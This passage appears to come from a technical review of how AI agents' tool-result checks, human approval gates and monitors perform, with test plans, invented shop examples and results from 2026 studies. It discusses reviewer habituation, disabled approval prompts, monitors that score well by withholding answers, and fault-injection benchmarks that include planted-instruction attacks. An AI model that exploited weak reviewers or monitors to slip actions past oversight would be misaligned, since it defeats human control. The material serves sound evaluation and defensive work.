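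When errors in the input were less common, the best response to a degraded tool was to stop checking. The less robust check no longer caught enough errors, and the robust one would have used more resources than it saved by preventing errors. Stopping may be acceptable for small, reversible actions, but the loss from a missed error in an irreversible one would be far greater than 10 units. The model is also purely theoretical and assumes that a check has no effect on later errors. In practice, it is useful as a reason to switch to a more independent check when tools start to disagree more often.

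### Holding and asking a person

A hold should lead to a particular next step. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish three reasons to pause:

- **Missing information.** If the user asks for a bonus for Sarah and the company employs two Sarahs, the agent should ask which one.
- **Unconfirmed state.** If the agent can't tell whether a server has restarted, it should run one limited check and then hand the task over if the answer is still unclear.
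- **Missing permission.** If the action creates a commitment that nobody has approved, the agent should describe the action and ask for approval.

They recommend recording the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, what the agent did next and the outcome. Without this record, a justified pause looks the same as a crash. Akewar and Ranjan add that waiting is appropriate when new evidence is on its way, and giving up is appropriate when no acceptable action exists.

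Zheng and colleagues optimistically assume that deferring to a person is always safe. If reviewers wrongly approved 10% of the unsafe actions they saw, and deferred actions were unsafe as often as the average proposal, the unsafe rate of the guard followed by the separate source would rise from 0.8% to 3.3%. The mix's rate would rise less, because it sends fewer actions to people, and would also end at 3.3%. If reviewers wrongly approved more than 10%, the guard followed by the separate source would be riskier than the mix.

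People seem to approve most requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent, though most of those commands were probably safe. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers' approval rate for agent-written code was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first, even though the code changes had not become smaller. Better code could explain part of the rise, but the trend followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date.

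*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget. A reviewer can read five requests a day carefully, but will start approving them by habit if there are five hundred. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, advises organisations to require approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and to audit human oversight regularly.

The content of the approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned off approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when they could see the evidence. A summary of the consequences seemed to help further, but that result was uncertain, and a confident but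 wrong summary could mislead reviewers.

For the disputed lamp order, a useful request would be: "Should I accept order 2291 for 40 lamps? Two systems report 62 in stock, but both use the same delivery records. The shelf sensors report 35. A staff count would show how many there are."

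## Measuring whether the checks work

The right rules for a gate depend on how often its checks miss errors and raise false alarms. A team can estimate these rates only by testing the checks on tasks whose answers it knows.

### The test plan

1. Collect tasks with known answers, preferably from real work.
2. Run them clean, with every tool working, both with and without the check.
3. Inject silent errors one at a time, changing one tool's result and leaving everything else alone.
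4. Inject a fault upstream of both the tool and its check, in something they may both depend on.

The known answers used to test a check need checking first. Gurram audited the 945 verifiable tasks in a benchmark and found that in 360 of them (38%), the sequence of tool calls stored as correct contradicted the request, for instance by naming a different product. Working out each answer from the request and the source data is safer than relying on the stored one.

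The clean runs provide a baseline for how agents behave when there is no fault. Kraishan's agents, for example, treated 26.8% of successful fault-free calls as a problem. Results also vary between runs. When Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice with identical settings, the scores differed on about 15% of tasks.

In step 3, the tester has to confirm that each fault reached the agent. In 118 of the 2,100 runs that Kaynar and colleagues set up with a fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. An agent that avoids its tools can look robust. Gurram's injected errors raised Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate by only 0.6 percentage points, but the model ran no tool in 165 of 175 runs and was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the injected errors.

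Some of the injected changes should be harmless. Otherwise, a check could score well by rejecting anything unusual. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues made about half of the changes in their faulty scenarios harmless.

### Why the last fault goes upstream

Step 3 leaves the check's own evidence intact. If an engineer changes stock_lookup's answer from 22 lamps to 62, order_ledger still returns 22 and the comparison fails, as it should. The comparison would fail whether or not the two tools read the same delivery records, so the test can't show whether they are independent. Step 4 corrupts the delivery records, as in the earlier test that entered a delivery twice. The check then raises an alarm only if it has another source of information.

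A test that corrupts only one tool leaves the second route correct, which is the best case for a cross-check. If some real errors start further upstream, where they can affect both routes, the test overstates the cross-check's value.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included a fault in which an airline tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. Agents could discover the error by reading the reservation, but they relied on the false report in 47 of 56 runs. They relied on it in all 56 when the researchers made the stored reservation match the report. With a similar fault in a shop's order data, the number rose from 22 of 25 runs to all 25 when the stored data matched the false report.

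These increases are small because the agents seldom read the evidence in time. In the main test of the airline fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They saw the contradicting record before relying on the report in only 17 of those 101 runs, afterwards in 27, and never in 57. A test should therefore record when the agent saw the contradicting evidence, since a check that runs after the decision can't prevent the mistake.

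*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) reports a case from a satellite catalogue in which two programs, written in different languages with different data structures, agreed on seven published counts. Three of the counts were wrong, one of them more than four times too high, because both programs imported the same misread definitions. Testing the check by breaking one program would have produced a mismatch, making the check appear to work. Changing the shared definitions would have exposed the weakness, because the programs would still have agreed.

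### What to count

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Missed errors | Share of wrong results that the check passes |
| False alarms | Share of correct results that it flags |
| Correct final decisions | Share of runs that end in the right action |
| Deferrals | Share of runs that go to a person |
| Added time and cost | Difference from the same tasks without the check |
| Joint-error ratio | How often two checks err together, divided by the product of their separate error rates |

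Suppose that the shop tests its comparison of stock_lookup with order_ledger on 400 orders. After an alarm, the agent reads the shelf sensors, and if they don't settle the matter it asks a person. The results, invented for illustration, are:

| Condition | Orders | Alarms | Right decision | Wrong decision | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 200 | 10 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| Error in stock_lookup | 100 | 90 | 70 | 12 | 18 |
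| Error in the delivery records | 100 | 5 | 3 | 95 | 2 |

The false-alarm rate was 10 in 200, or 5%. The check missed 10% of the errors in stock_lookup and 95% of those in the delivery records. It flagged delivery errors at the same 5% rate as correct results, so an alarm gave no information about whether a delivery record was wrong.

A test that stopped at step 3 would have credited the check with catching 90% of errors. If 30% of real errors started in the delivery records, it would catch

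0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 5% = 64.5%.

The clean runs are the best guide to how much time the check adds, because most results in ordinary use are correct. If each comparison takes 2 seconds and each of the three deferrals in 200 orders takes 5 minutes of someone's time, the check adds an average of 2 + (3 × 300) / 200 = 6.5 seconds per order, of which 4.5 seconds come from the deferrals.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) combines missed errors and false alarms into a single score, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The shop's check would score 85 points for errors in stock_lookup and zero for errors in the delivery records. The paper also presents a system that examines an agent's finished work. In a test on 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty and one clean version, the system caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs.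 On a separate set of 100 tasks, it cost about $298, 23% less than the strongest competing system.

A check can look better than it is when it withholds answers, because a withheld answer isn't counted as wrong. Gurram tested a simple monitor that withheld 33.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and cut the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have cut the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from picking out wrong answers. With a stricter scoring method, the monitor did no better than chance.

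### Counting joint errors

The joint-error ratio for two checks is

P(both wrong) / (P(first wrong) × P(second wrong)).

It equals 1 if the errors are independent and exceeds 1 if they tend to coincide. Suppose that the shop adds a model that reads the delivery and sales records and judges whether each stock figure is plausible. On the 200 orders with wrong figures, the two checks give these counts:

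| Source of the error | Ledger check missed | Model missed | Both missed | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stock_lookup (100) | 10 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Delivery records (100) | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90.25 | 1.0 |
| Both sources (200) | 105 | 115 | 92 | 60.4 | 1.5 |

The checks look independent in each of the first two rows. The dependence appears only when the sample contains both kinds of error, because both checks are likely to miss an error in the delivery records. If the sample had contained only stock_lookup errors, the shop would have concluded that the pair misses 2% of errors.

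The combined ratio also depends on the mix of faults, so the shop should weight the rows by how often each kind occurs in practice. If a tenth of real errors started in the delivery records, 10.8% of errors would get past both checks. Their separate miss rates would predict 5.1%, giving a ratio of 2.1.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports results from two models that judge whether documents support a claim. Both models were wrong on 66 claims, about 3.1 times the 21.6 expected if their errors were independent.

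Two checks can share most of their errors and still have a ratio near 1, because the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of their error rates. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrongly approved 75.0% of unsafe changes and Phi-4-mini 63.6% when they read the same upstream data. Both approved 62.9%, which is 1.32 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The highest possible ratio was 1.33, and Qwen3-4B approved nearly every unsafe change that Phi-4-mini did. When checks fail this often, the share of one check's errors that the other catches is a more informative measure to report.

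### When errors are rare

As in the NabaOS example, false alarms make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary use than in tests. Suppose that 2% of tool results are wrong, and that a check catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. For 1,000 results, the counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct result | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

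Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. In general, if b is the share of results that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Catching every error would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 65%. Even with the 97% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate that Sanayei and colleagues measured, about half of a check's alarms would be false.

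*HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar problem for language models that look for invented citations. It calculates that if about 2% of citations are invented, one in six of those flagged by the most precise model is actually invented, compared with about one in 39 for the least precise.

An alarm is still useful, since in the example the chance of an error is 27% after an alarm, compared with 2% before it. That is a good reason to try another route, but usually not to discard the result or interrupt a person.

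### What a clean record proves

A check that catches every injected error may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all n errors in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a check catches all 100 errors in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 errors with no misses.

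These trials have to be independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 trials and an apparent bound of 1%. But if repeated runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for related reports gives 300 / (1 + 0.5 × 9), or about 55 independent trials, and the bound rises to 5.5%.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of fault included in the test. For example, the gate built by Zheng and colleagues exceeded its 5% target on some faults left out of its calibration.

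### AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) is an open-source workbench that automates much of steps 2 and 3. It runs an agent with its real tools and records every tool response. It then runs the agent again, replaying the recorded responses but altering one of them. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the live tool. A developer can then add a fix and run the agent a third time with the same fault.

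The workbench includes 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four faults are tool failures such as timeouts, four are bad data such as stale or empty results, and four are attacks such as planted instructions. Checks written in code determine whether the agent passed. A language-model judge separately labels how the agent responded, including whether it "propagated" the fault by treating bad data as correct.

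| Agent | Tool failures passed (of 40) | Bad data passed (of 40) | Attacks passed (of 40) | Failed by code, all 120 | "Propagated" by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 12.5% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 40 | 19 | 37 | 20.0% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 20.0% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 25.8% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 35.8% | 55% |

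DeepSeek scores well ahead of Llama on the code checks, but the two are level on the judge's scores. Mazumder and Lia rely on the code checks and treat the judge's figure as an upper bound. But the judge agreed fairly well with two human annotators on labels of this type, scoring 0.87 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The code checks look for particular patterns, so they may be missing real failures. The sensible next step would be for people to read the runs where the code checks and the judge disagree.

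Other studies also found that the choice of scorer matters. In Gurram's paired runs, a wrong argument raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points when code checked each run against the correct tool results. The increase was 2.5 points when the judges were a panel of three language models that had seen a description of each task but not its correct answer. Kaynar and colleagues found that two model judges agreed on 94% of runs when comparing answers with known ones, but on 67% when classifying the agent's behaviour.

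Even a judge that has been given a description of a fault can mistake the fault's presence for the agent's reliance on it. He et al. gave one judge a description of the fault and the evidence against it. Of the runs it classified, 20 contained a fault that the agent had not relied on, and the judge wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them.

AgentCheck is most useful for testing a fix. Automatic retries raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on stale data fell from 4 to 3. Small changes may not reflect the fix, because Llama's score on API errors was 8 in the main test and 5 in a later run without any fix. With a score of 10 out of 10, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 26%.

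The workbench alters only one tool response at a time, so it doesn't cover step 4. Even if a second tool relies on the same faulty data, its recorded response will still be correct.

### Whether agents can trust their own verification

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents check their own work. Ten agents attempted 89 command-line tasks three times each. Three language models read each run, located the first complete solution and classified what the agent's next checks found. The researchers then repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official grader to see whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

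| Measure | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its solution | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions it caught | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Correct solutions it passed | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Detected errors it repaired | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

An agent's report of an error was therefore good evidence of one, but a solution that passed was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. This is largely because only 31.9% of the first solutions were right. If the same checks ran on tool results of which 2% were wrong, a pass would be reliable, but only about 11% of the reported errors would be real.

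The base rate also complicates comparisons between agents. Qwen3.5-9B caught 69.8% of its wrong solutions and GPT-5.5 caught 49.6%, but the solutions GPT-5.5 passed were right more than twice as often (64.2% against 29.8%) because more of its first solutions were right (49.2% against 12.0%). GPT-5.5 may have caught a smaller share of its mistakes because they were harder to spot, though the study did not test this.

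These figures depend partly on the three models that labelled the runs. Their accuracy was between 77% and 87% on 20 runs with labels corrected by people. All the agents used the same software, which included no instruction to verify their work, so other setups may give different rates.

Checking and revising still raised average accuracy, from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end of the run. Luo and colleagues then trained three Qwen models on examples in which a stronger model took over after the student model's first solution, checked it and repaired any errors. The trained models' success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, partly because their first solutions improved too.
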